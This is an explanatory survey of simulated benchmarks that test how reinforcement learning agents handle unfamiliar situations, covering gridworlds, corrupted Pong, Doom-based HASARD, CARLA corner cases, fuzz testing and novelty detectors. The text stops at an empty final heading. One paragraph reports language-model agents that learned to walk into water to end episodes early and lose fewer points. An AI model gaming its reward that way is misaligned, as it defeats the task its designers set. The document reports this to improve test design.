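# Simulated benchmarks for testing how reinforcement learning agents respond to out-of-distribution situations

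## What is an out-of-distribution situation, and what counts as a safe response?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well things went, and changes over many attempts to collect more reward. Programs trained this way often work well in the conditions they were trained in and badly elsewhere. Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data or situations in the program's training. A bad action in such a situation can injure someone on a road or in a factory, so researchers have built simulated benchmarks, which are standard tests that put a trained program into an unfamiliar situation and record what happens.

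*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) describes a case with most of the usual features. A simulated car drives through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its earlier experience comes from the same town with nothing blocking the road, but now a vending machine stands in its lane. A forward-facing camera supplies a 64-by-64-pixel colour image twenty times a second, and the software must set the throttle, brake and steering in response to each image.

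The software that drives the car is an agent, a system that repeatedly receives observations (here, camera images) and chooses actions. Its policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In RL, the reward shapes the policy. For a car, the reward might increase with progress along the road and decrease when the car leaves the lane. One run from start to finish is an episode. The test is closed-loop because the agent's actions change what it observes next. For example, if it steers left, the next image shows the view from further left.

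A policy produces an action for every image, even one showing something it has never encountered. If the road was always empty in training, the policy was never rewarded for braking for a vending machine, so it may simply drive on. Maguire and colleagues assumed this worst case. In place of a trained RL agent, they used the simulator's own autopilot with collision avoidance switched off. Such substitutions are common. Several important benchmarks use agents trained by imitation learning, which copies recorded expert behaviour, and some supply laser scans or plain numbers instead of images.

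### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observed in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that "out-of-distribution" has no generally agreed precise definition, and they separated two ideas that usually share the name.

The first is distributional shift, in which test data come from a different probability distribution than the training data. A delivery drone faces such a shift if its vision system learned from daytime pictures and it then flies at night. The second idea, which Sinha and colleagues call functional uncertainty, concerns a particular model's domain of competence, meaning the inputs on which its individual predictions can be trusted. An input can fall outside that domain without any distributional shift, because a finite training set represents rare cases poorly even when the test data come from the same source.

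*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two sets of inputs. The first contains every input drawn from the training distribution. The second, the model's scope, contains every input x for which the model's answer f(x) is correct. The sets only partly overlap. The network used in the paper correctly labelled a photograph of a cat that had been brightened far beyond the training pictures, which put it outside the first set. It mislabelled an unaltered photograph of a frog from the same collection as the training pictures, which was inside the first set. A monitor that rejects inputs outside the training distribution would therefore discard the correct answer about the cat and accept the wrong one about the frog.

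The same split appears when a machine has to move. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) gives two examples from a simulated robot car, which should ignore a corridor's new colour but not traffic cones that were absent from its training data.

Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and stop asking whether an input is OOD. The argument is strong for image classifiers, because a labelled dataset shows which answers are wrong. It is harder to apply to agents. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that RL data contain no labels, which is one reason why definitions in the field conflict. An agent in front of a vending machine may have several acceptable actions, and it may take seconds to become clear whether the one it chose was competent.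 A simulated test can get round this by using both senses of OOD in turn. The designer changes the environment, so the situation is known to be new, and then runs the episode to find out whether the agent can cope.

Where "new" begins is a matter of choice. In the same brightness example, doubling the brightness reduced the network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, and no principle settles whether that drop makes the brighter pictures OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) narrows the term by adding a third boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for. The paper reserves "OOD" for inputs inside that domain but outside the training distribution. By this definition, a car designed for dry roads that meets snow has left its design domain, which engineers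 could have guarded against with a rule about weather. A vending machine on a dry road is OOD, and is harder to handle because nobody thought to write a rule for it.

### Four kinds of novelty

A situation can be new in its appearance, objects, layout or dynamics (how the world responds to an action). Nightfall changes the appearance of a road learned by day. A vending machine that was absent from training is a new object. A roundabout is a new layout for a car trained on motorways. Worn tyres change the dynamics because they grip less.

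Some situations are hard to place in these categories. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), every surrounding vehicle in training moved at between 15 and 35 metres per second, so a stationary vehicle was OOD, although vehicles themselves were familiar. Dynamics can also change without any visible sign. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of a tennis ball that looks like any other but bounces higher, which an agent can discover only by interacting with it. Novelty also depends on the agent's sensors and assumptions. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a test environment for agents in changing worlds, notes that flipping a layout creates a novelty for an agent that navigates by a fixed plan of the place, but perhaps not for one that measures distances with a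 laser scanner.

A stricter scheme comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write one step of interaction as a joint probability over the state of the world s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

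Each factor on the right can change separately. The first describes how the scene is arranged at the start of an episode; the second, how sensors turn the scene into an observation; the third, how the hardware and software carry out the policy; the fourth, the dynamics; and the fifth, the reward. Changes in appearance can fall under three of these factors. A repainted wall belongs to the starting state, a light that moves during the episode belongs to the dynamics, and a tilted camera belongs to the observation mechanism. Testing a policy with new paint doesn't show whether it can handle a tilted camera, and Wibowo and colleagues want every claim of robustness to name the component that the experimenters changed.

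They also construct a shift that an agent cannot detect without moving. Suppose the agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. The starting images have exactly the same statistics as before, and the change can be detected only when the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

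### Why a test on still images does not carry over

A reinforcement learning agent's mistake affects the situations it faces next, and the penalty can grow quickly. An image classifier, by contrast, is usually tested on a fixed set of pictures, where a wrong answer about one has no effect on the others.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated a result that two of them had proved earlier. It concerns a policy that imitates an expert and errs with probability ε on the situations the expert visits. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps. In a closed loop, where errors do affect later inputs, the expected number can reach T²ε, because a mistake at any step may carry the policy into a situation the expert never visited, and there it may err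 at every remaining step. For ten seconds of driving at twenty decisions a second, with one error in a thousand, the first formula gives 0.2 mistakes and the second gives 40. The second figure is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

The bound applies to imitation learners. An RL agent trains on the results of its own actions, so it has had some chance to learn from its mistakes, but only from mistakes that were possible in the training environment. For example, after swerving round a vending machine, it may face a kerb at an angle that never occurred in training.

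For driving systems, this distinction separates open-loop from closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares a policy's output with a recording of an expert, but the output doesn't control the vehicle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the two kinds of test disagree because open-loop scores describe the policy in states the expert reached, while closed-loop scores describe it in states it reaches by itself. Only closed-loop tests can show whether a policy recovers from an error. Some designs fall between the two. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded real driving, now includes views rendered in advance near the human driver's path, but as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, a model in that test never sees a view that its own plan produced.

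The timing of errors also matters. Developers train perception systems on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but the weather usually stays the same throughout a single trip, so errors come in runs. A detector that misses an obstacle in one frame out of fifty may do no harm if the misses are scattered, but may cause a crash if they happen in a row, even though its average accuracy is the same. Sinha and colleagues list how to tell sporadic errors from persistent ones as an open question.

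Sinha and colleagues also count changes that the robot causes itself as distributional shift. For example, a drone might gather its data while flying cautiously and then fly aggressively. Wibowo and colleagues do not count a change that comes only from further learning, because their definition requires a change in some factor in the equation above. That definition suits benchmark designers, who control those factors, but the wider usage is closer to what safety engineers have to worry about.

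### What a safe response consists of

This supports Sinha and colleagues' main argument that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole system, not the accuracy of one learned part. A drone's vision system may miss both a rare bird far away and a tree close by, but only the second miss is likely to end in a collision. The robot must also act at every moment, even when an alarm has just signaled that its vision is unreliable. Sinha and colleagues sort the resulting problems by timescale, from split-second decisions through whole episodes to the months over which engineers collect data and retrain.

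A benchmark can measure different abilities at different points in an episode. First, the agent, or a separate detector that watches it, has to register that the situation is new. An emergency response may then briefly replace the normal policy so that the agent stops or steers clear. For the rest of the episode, the agent has to carry on safely, perhaps more slowly or by another route, since a delivery robot that halts for good at the first unfamiliar parcel is of little use. Alternatively, it can hand over control to a more capable human or program. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) stress that human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and that frequent false alarms make them less attentive. They suggest that detectors might also separate negligible nuisances, such as the repainted corridor, from real hazards,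 such as the cones.

The last response, adapting, needs its own measurement. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate damage from a change separately from the later recovery, because an agent's initial performance may not show how fast it will learn, or whether it will improve at all. None of these measurements means much if the agent has already practised on the test. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) criticises the CARLA Challenge, a driving contest built on ten dangerous traffic scenarios, for letting entrants train on the same scenarios, which meant that a high score revealed nothing about how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

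Whether any action on this list is safe depends on the situation. Many designs rely on a fallback, a response fixed in advance, and for a car the obvious choice is hard braking. Maguire and colleagues note that it is sometimes the only choice, because the car may be unable to swerve round the obstacle. But with a lorry close behind on a wet road, hard braking can cause a crash. Cutting the motors usually makes a robot arm harmless, but it makes a drone fall. Even a controlled landing may put the drone on a busy road, an example Sinha and colleagues give of a fallback that adds a hazard. A fair test therefore has to compare the agent's response with the alternatives it had at that moment. In some scenarios every alternative ends in a collision, and the best response is the one that leads to the slowest collision.

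### Why simulation, and why images are hard

Running such tests on real roads would mean staging the same near-crash once for every method being compared. Waiting for unusual events to occur naturally is no better. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which can be tilted, half hidden, printed on shirts or held upside down by traffic officers. Each variant is rare, and a mistake about any of them can be fatal. A simulator can produce rare cases on demand and repeat them exactly, but they may not be the right cases to test. Sinha and colleagues complained in 2022 that inflexible simulators limited researchers to crude changes, such as swapping cups for bowls, which may not resemble the failures of a mature system.

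In camera images, how much the pixels change is a poor guide to danger. One small image from the car in CARLA contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Dusk alters nearly all of them and may require only headlights, whereas a distant obstacle five pixels wide and five high alters about 0.6%. Comparing a new image with the training set also helps less than one might expect. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that in spaces with so many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never fall between the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

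## How are novel situations built into a simulated environment?

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of how a trained agent copes with a changed environment. On a grid of at most ten by ten cells, the agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal. It loses one point per step, gains 50 at the goal and has at most 100 steps. After training, the bridge moves one cell up or down at random, and the agent has to cross again without further training.

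Rainbow and A2C, two RL algorithms that were recent at the time, trained for a million steps each. In the shifted world, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, respectively. An agent that pushes against a wall for a whole episode scores −100. Some of the trained agents did this, while others ran straight at the lava. The agents received the grid as a table of numbers, so they did not fail because of trouble reading an image.

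Leike and colleagues deliberately trained the agent on one layout. If it had practised on many lava worlds with the bridge in different places, a bridge one cell further up would have been just another example. They point out that an agent can pass in two ways. It can look for the lava and steer round it, or it can learn a route that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout. An agent using the second method can survive a small shift without noticing it, so a good score doesn't show that the agent registered the change. They offer their worlds as minimal checks. An algorithm that fails on a small grid is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated, but passing shows very little.

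*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used the same suite to test language models as agents. Before training, they scored far below zero on the lava test. After RL training they did well, and their validation scores stayed close to their training scores. They did worse in another world, an island that the agent must cross without touching the water. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, apparently because drowning ended the episode and lost them fewer points than a long, aimless search for the goal. Any test that deducts points for time and ends at the first accident can teach an agent to do this, so designers need to count accidents as well as points.

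A gridworld lets a designer change one thing at a time. In the one used by Wibowo and colleagues, the agent can start on the right side instead of the bottom, obstacles that used to stand still can move one cell per step, or the agent's view of its surroundings can shift by one cell in both directions. They can also leave the world unchanged and cut the penalty for hitting an obstacle from 10 points to 1. Each change affects a single component, so if the agent fails, the experimenter knows which one caused the failure. The cause gets harder to isolate as the scenes become more realistic.

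### Corrupted images

The simplest way to make a camera image unfamiliar is to damage it. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) does this with Pong, the table-tennis video game. An RL agent learned to play from clean screen images. The experimenters then altered the images in four ways, each at five severities, producing 20 versions of the game.

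| Corruption | Effect on the image | Severities, mild to severe |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to every pixel, with standard deviation σ | σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | Turns a share p of the pixels fully dark or fully bright | p = 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17, 0.27 |
| Motion blur | Smears the image at a random angle, with radius ρ and spread σ | (ρ, σ) = (10, 3), (15, 5), (15, 8), (15, 12), (20, 15) |
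| Pixelation | Shrinks width and height to a fraction f, then enlarges the result | f = 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 |

At the most severe level of pixelation, the image keeps only a sixteenth of its original pixels. The same benchmark includes two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, in which agents receive numbers rather than images. The experimenters changed the physics in these problems. For example, gravity in the cart problem ranges from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value.

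Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first ran the trained agent in the altered versions, then tested the detectors only on those in which it failed. This fits Guérin and colleagues' view of monitors, in which a detector shouldn't be penalized for failing to flag light noise if the agent still plays well. In Pong, this filter removed few versions because agents that worked from images failed in almost all of them, while agents that received numbers tolerated more. The detectors in Pong also caught heavy noise more easily than milder noise.

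However, the filter makes the benchmark specific to one agent. If another team trains its agent on slightly noisy images, that agent will survive more of the versions, and its detector will face a different and probably harder set of cases. The two detectors' scores would be comparable only if both teams used the same agent.

Corrupting the agent's observations also leaves out most of what makes an emergency. The ball and paddles still follow the same rules, and only the agent's view of them has changed. Because the noise covers the whole screen, there is nothing to steer around, and slowing down wouldn't help. A corrupted game can test whether a detector raises an alarm, and perhaps whether the agent should give up control, but not whether the agent would avoid an obstacle.

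### Held-out levels

Many games use procedural generation, in which a program places walls, goals and hazards at random. Experimenters can easily generate many levels this way, then train an agent on some and test it on others. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), each level is a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal, and the agent sees the grid as coloured pixels. In the harder version, it sees only the three-by-three area around it and uncovers the rest by moving. The experimenters recorded the percentage of levels the agent solved and the percentage in which it stepped on the lava. They need both because an episode can also time out after 50 steps. An agent that has learned to stand still never reaches the goal or the lava, but its average score would be much like that of an agent that succeeds half the time and dies the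 other half.

A held-out level is new to the agent, but it comes from the same generator as the training levels, so strictly speaking it belongs to the training distribution. To make a level out-of-distribution, the designer has to go beyond the generator's range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a seven-by-seven lava world whose random generator places between 0 and 20 lava tiles. A level with 30 tiles would be outside that range, but a level with 12 would be within it even if the arrangement were unfamiliar.

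The line between familiar and new levels can even move during training. The same work studied ACCEL, a training method that edits its own levels by adding or removing lava. ACCEL began with empty rooms but soon produced more lava than the methods it was compared with. When the training program generates the levels, experimenters have to check what it generated before they call a test level new.

Unlike corrupted images, held-out levels test whether an agent has learned a skill or only memorised a route. But they rearrange familiar parts, so any lava in them works as it did in training, where the agent touched it many times.

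### Known hazards in first person

The same limitation applies to *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a much richer benchmark with six tasks built on the engine of Doom, a 1990s first-person shooter. The agent sees a 160-by-120-pixel colour image with a 90-degree field of view, and an episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one simulated minute. In one task, the agent gathers weapons and carries them back to base without exceeding a weight limit. In the others, it collects health items among poisonous ones, fires rockets at distant enemies while sparing bystanders, leaps between platforms above lava, climbs down a cave without long falls, or detonates barrels without hurting anyone.

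HASARD keeps two accounts. The reward measures progress on the task, and a separate cost measures harm, such as poison picked up or bystanders hit. The agent's policy π should collect as much reward as possible while its cost stays within a budget ξ:

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ ξ

Here V_r is the expected total reward and V_c is the expected total cost. If a single score combined the two, an agent could offset the penalty for injuring a bystander by earning a few extra points.

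Tomilin and colleagues trained six RL algorithms for 500 million steps each, with five repetitions. On the easiest level of the health-item task, PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, earned a reward of 50.8 at a cost of 52.4. PPOPID, which keeps adjusting the weight it gives to safety much as a thermostat adjusts heating, earned about a quarter less reward (38.2) at a cost of 4.9. On the hardest level, PPO earned 53.2 at a cost of 68.3, while PPOPID earned about three quarters less (13.5) at a cost of 5.1. A third algorithm, which subtracted the cost from the reward, learned to pick up almost nothing on the hardest level, ending with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02. Across the benchmark, PPOPID kept to its cost budgets most reliably and usually earned more reward than the other algorithms that did so.

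Each agent in these results was scored on the same level it trained on, after millions of steps in which it could learn what poison does. HASARD therefore measures whether an agent can learn from images to avoid a danger it has already met, and what it gives up to do so, but not how it responds to a danger at the first encounter.

Its difficulty levels contain the material for such a test, because the higher ones add new hazards and don't just speed things up. In the weapon-carrying task, the third level adds decoy items, which weigh the agent down and earn nothing, and pits of acid. An experimenter could train an agent without the pits, stop all learning, add them, and record the cost without showing it to the agent. The choice of training level would matter. The first level is a plain, open map, and the second has raised ground that the agent can cross only by jumping. An agent trained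 on the first level and tested on the third might fail because it never learned to jump, and that would reveal nothing about its response to acid. Starting from the second level and adding only the pits would be cleaner. The designers also made every cost avoidable, so an agent that fell in could not blame the map. (Their own use of the levels runs the other way. Training through all three in turn nearly tripled the reward on the hardest health-item level, but it would use up the novelty.)

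An agent also has to be competent before anyone can learn much from its failures. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested safe RL algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks. On five of them, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images, not even one that ignored safety. Adding an unfamiliar obstacle to those five tasks would not show much yet, because the agents have no good behaviour for it to disrupt.

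### Rare events in CARLA

Much of this research on driving uses CARLA, the simulator in which Maguire and colleagues' vending machine blocked the road. CARLA supplies towns, traffic, pedestrians, weather and simulated sensors, including cameras and laser scanners. A script sets where everything starts and what it does next. Researchers can therefore change the road itself, as in the CARNOVEL driving tasks, or add something strange to an unchanged road.

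Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues (2024), in *3CSim*, took the second course and wrote 32 strange events, or corner cases, by hand. They sort them into three classes:

- State anomalies are things that look like something else. A billboard tells people to "stop" in connection with sneezing, a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a STOP sign on it, and a video advertisement shows a life-sized person holding a soft drink.
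- Behaviour anomalies are familiar things that act wrongly. A car comes the wrong way down a one-way street, or a loose shopping trolley rolls downhill into the lane.
- Evidence-based anomalies come with a warning. A football rolls out from between parked cars a moment before the child who is chasing it, and luggage sits badly on a roof before it falls.

Users can run each case in nine kinds of weather, make the traffic denser, and change when the luggage drops. The simulation is deterministic, so two driving systems can face the same event. A run ends after a set time, at a collision, or when the car has stood still for too long. Users also choose the rule for success, which can be as simple as "no collision" or can weigh a collision with a person more heavily than one with a small traffic sign.

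The three classes need different scoring rules, and a plain collision count suits only some of them. A car should drive past the sneezing billboard, but one that brakes hard in front of it and hits nothing would still pass under a collision count. In the football case, a car that slows when the ball appears and a car that slows when the child appears may both avoid an accident in light traffic and good weather. Moving the child's entrance half a second earlier might separate them. 3CSim allows that kind of adjustment, but Čávojský and colleagues report no results for any driving agent, so their work does not yet show which of the 32 cases are hard.

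### Acting in a scene or watching a recording

CARLA can also produce recordings, which are a narrower test. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) uses it to make video clips of events that are anomalous because of how people relate to each other. For example, a child running along the pavement may look the same whether heading towards a parent or away from one, but only the second should worry a driver. The collection has 108 clips, totalling about 540,000 frames. Sixty-five of the clips show an anomaly from one of 15 classes, including bag theft, a police chase and a dog leaving its owner. Each frame has a label recording whether the anomaly has begun.

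Nguyen and colleagues staged normal versions of the anomaly scenes, in which nothing goes wrong, so that detectors could not succeed by recognizing the scenery alone. The collection lists only 13 of these normal clips, so many anomalies must share one. Most of the remaining normal footage comes from an existing set of ordinary CARLA drives.

Even the best of the 11 detectors scored only 57.15% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The worst scored about 37%, which means it tended to rank normal frames as stranger than the novel ones. The experimenters also tested a vision-language model, a program that produces text answers to questions about images. When they asked whether anything in the scene was dangerous, the output was "yes" for every frame, including the normal ones.

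These clips are an open-loop test, though. A detector that flags the running child two seconds late loses some points for the frames it missed, whereas in a closed-loop scenario the same delay can determine whether the car hits the child. Clips do make the comparison equal, since every detector is tested on the same frames. They can also come from real footage, as six of SENSE-VAD's do.

Because of practical limits in CARLA, Nguyen and colleagues needed three versions of it to make the clips. Version 0.9.12 handled crowds and chases well, but a fault prevented them from attaching a bag to a character's hand, which version 0.9.15 allowed. They used version 0.10.0 for the dog because it runs on a newer graphics engine with better animal movement. They also tried video-generating AI models but rejected them, partly because the results broke the laws of physics when several people interacted.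 Designers therefore test the rare events that their simulator can animate, which may differ from what goes wrong on roads.

A deeper weakness of hand-written lists, such as a list of 32 corner cases, is that they contain only what their writers thought of. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a case from real traffic. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars missed ramp-closure signs and drove into motorway construction zones. It was the company's second recall in little more than a month, and each recall deals with a situation that someone has already seen.

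### Searching for failures

In fuzz testing, a program generates the situations. The technique comes from software engineering, where testers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something fails. For an RL agent, the input is a starting situation. The fuzzer generates one, runs the agent, checks whether the agent failed, and uses the result to choose the next situation, often by making small random changes to one that looked promising.

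Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing on three problems. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the tests vary one number, its starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground that 15 numbers describe. In CARLA, 66 numbers set the route, the weather, the car's starting state and the positions of other vehicles, and the tests can change 63 of them. The fuzzers change these numbers and never edit an image directly. The three RL agents were already fairly reliable, failing in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random situations.

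A search like this can generate impossible tasks, such as a route that no car could complete. Kang and colleagues therefore reran every failed situation with a second, more robust policy, and counted the failure only if that policy succeeded. This rule is conservative because it discards possible situations that defeat both policies along with the impossible ones. In CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random situations.

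Each method then had 12 hours per problem, and the experimenters repeated everything five times. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes. The last column gives the number of groups the experimenters found when they sorted the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups of crash behaviour in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
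| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing did surprisingly well on the two simpler problems. It came second on both, and the winner beat it by only 2% on MountainCar. This is mainly because it spends no time working out what to test next, so it can run more tests. It got through about 627,000 MountainCar episodes in 12 hours. In CARLA, where every episode is slow, it managed about 2,400, and guided testing began to help. MDPFuzz found a crash in 15.2% of its CARLA runs, compared with 6.6% for random testing, although MDPFuzz's results varied a great deal between repetitions.

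Two crashes count as distinct if they differ in starting situation or in the path the agent took, so a fuzzer can reach a high total by finding small variations of one accident. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes, but they fell into just two groups, as the last column shows. G-Model found about a hundred fewer, but they were far more varied. It uses a generative model to learn what normal situations look like and then produce departures from them, which makes it the closest of these methods to a search for OOD situations. The starting situations that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so running one fuzzer for twelve hours evidently gives a poor idea of how many ways an agent can fail.

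In CARLA, a "crash" includes any run in which the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps. A car that stops safely in front of a blocked road and waits therefore counts as a crash, so the crash counts can't measure emergency responses without a stricter rule.

Kang and colleagues also examined how the crashes could be used, but only on BipedalWalker, since the same work in CARLA would have taken over a month of training. First they retrained the agent on a mixture of crash data and normal data, then ran the fuzzers on it again. After the agent trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes, but MDPFuzz found 30.7% more, and the agent's failure rate in ordinary random situations rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Only training on crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found the fewest, reduced the number of crashes that every method could find, by between 2% and 79.5%.

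Their second use was in a warning system, a classifier that predicted from 25 consecutive steps of observations and actions whether the robot was about to crash. It was usually more than 95% accurate, even on crashes from a fuzzer whose data it had not trained on, and it raised false alarms in at most 5.2% of normal cases. However, the crash examples were the last 25 steps before each fall, when the robot may already have been toppling. The result shows that different falls look alike near the end, but the experiment did not test whether the warning would come early enough for the robot to save itself.

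### Changes that are new and changes that are dangerous

When researchers add noise to the Pong screen, they know the image is new and have to test whether the change affects the agent. Fuzzing instead finds situations where the agent fails, but these may be quite ordinary, since the walking robot already fell on 1.6% of randomly generated ground. The crash counts therefore combine unfamiliar situations with familiar ones that the agent handles badly. This matters little to an engineer who wants fewer accidents, but a researcher studying how agents respond to novelty can't use the counts without separating the two.

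A test of emergency behaviour needs situations that are both new and dangerous, and the benchmarks above show how to check for this. The designer can keep the changed feature out of training, as Leike and colleagues did with the bridge, then run the unprotected agent to confirm that it fails, as in altered Pong, and finally confirm that some other policy succeeds, as Kang and colleagues did. Without that last check, a benchmark may contain many accidents that no policy could have prevented, and every method will look equally bad. However, the check also removes scenarios in which a collision is certain, which need a different score, such as speed at impact.

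Danger shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing novel situations, either. If a benchmark keeps only the changes that make the agent fail, it doesn't penalize a detector that reacts to everything unfamiliar. On a road, that detector would make the car brake for every new advertisement. A designer can catch this by keeping some harmless novelties in the test, labeling them as harmless, and counting each needless stop as an error. 3CSim's billboards could serve as harmless novelties.

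## Can an agent tell that its situation is new?

To find out when not to trust a policy, researchers add a detector, a program that scores how unusual each moment is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They fit the detector on normal episodes only, because they can't collect examples of situations they haven't foreseen. Most detectors for RL agents measure how badly a network reconstructs the current observation, how much several models disagree, or how far a prediction of the next observation is from the actual one.

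### Three signals and how they fail

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation into a much shorter list of numbers and then expands the list into a copy of the original. If E is the compressing half, D is the expanding half and o_t is the observation at step t, then:

reconstruction error = ‖o_t − D(E(o_t))‖²

For an image, this means subtracting the copy from the original at every pixel, squaring the differences and adding them up. A network trained on empty roads should copy an empty road well and a vending machine badly.

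*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can accurately reconstruct anomalies even far outside the training data, so detectors that rely on reconstruction error miss them completely. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds drawn as images. Adding lava around the goal produced reconstruction errors that overlapped so much with those from the ordinary level that no threshold could separate the two.

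A small new object may not raise the score much, even if the copy is poor. The 64-by-64 image from the car in CARLA has 12,288 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the copy leaves out a distant obstacle five pixels wide and five high, and is wrong by 0.5 on each of the obstacle's 75 values, the obstacle adds 75 × 0.25, or about 19, to the squared error. A faint blur that shifts every value in the image by 0.05 adds about 31.

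Disagreement comes from an ensemble, a group of M models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. Each model m predicts the next observation, ô_m, and the detector measures how far the predictions lie from their average, ō:

disagreement = (1/M) Σ ‖ô_m − ō‖²

The models should agree where they had plenty of training data and disagree where they had little. However, the formula compares their predictions only with each other, not with what happens next. Suppose a car's brakes lose half their force on an ordinary dry road. The road, the speed and the braking command are all familiar, so every model predicts the usual slowdown and the disagreement stays low. Disagreement may also stay low on an unfamiliar image if models with the same design and similar training data make the same mistake.

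Prediction error does use the outcome. A world model, which is a network that learns how the environment responds to actions, takes the current observation and action and predicts the next observation, ô_{t+1}. The detector compares the prediction with what arrives:

prediction error = ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖²

With the weak brakes, this error rises as soon as the car fails to slow down. By then the agent has already acted, so the signal always comes at least one step late.

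Prediction error also rises when something familiar is hard to predict, such as a pedestrian's next step. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) therefore divides the error by the model's predicted spread, so that errors count for less where the model is uncertain. If the model also predicts a wide spread in unfamiliar situations, this division would lower scores that should be high.

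Using prediction error to judge a policy also assumes that the policy should be unsure where the world model makes large errors. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, on the grounds that the policy and the world model trained on the same data. Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between their world model's errors and how evenly the policy spread its probability over the possible actions. A policy may strongly favour one action in a situation that the world model predicts badly. This is a reason to have a separate detector, but it also means an alarm doesn't establish that the policy is about to fail.

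Detectors can miss changes that happen slowly. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained RL agents to control four simulated walking and hopping robots from numerical readings. Each agent ran normally for 300 steps, then a steadily growing error was added to its velocity readings for up to 700 more. A detector checked for unusually large errors in a world model's predictions. For each robot and detector setting, there was a rate of growth below which the detector almost never raised an alarm and above which it nearly always did. A larger world model predicted more accurately but hardly changed this rate, because the detector measured prediction errors relative to their normal spread, which had also shrunk.

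Hopper, a one-legged robot, could fall too soon for an alarm to help. When the error in its readings grew by 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, and no detector raised an alarm. Hopper falls easily, though, and did so in about half its episodes even when its readings had almost no error. Hong also reports that every detector missed an error that swung back and forth, and attributes this to a basic limit of prediction error. But the detectors may have missed it partly because it was smaller than the growing errors. It never exceeded 0.5, whereas an error that grows by only 0.004 per step reaches 2.8 after 700 steps.

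### From a score to an alarm

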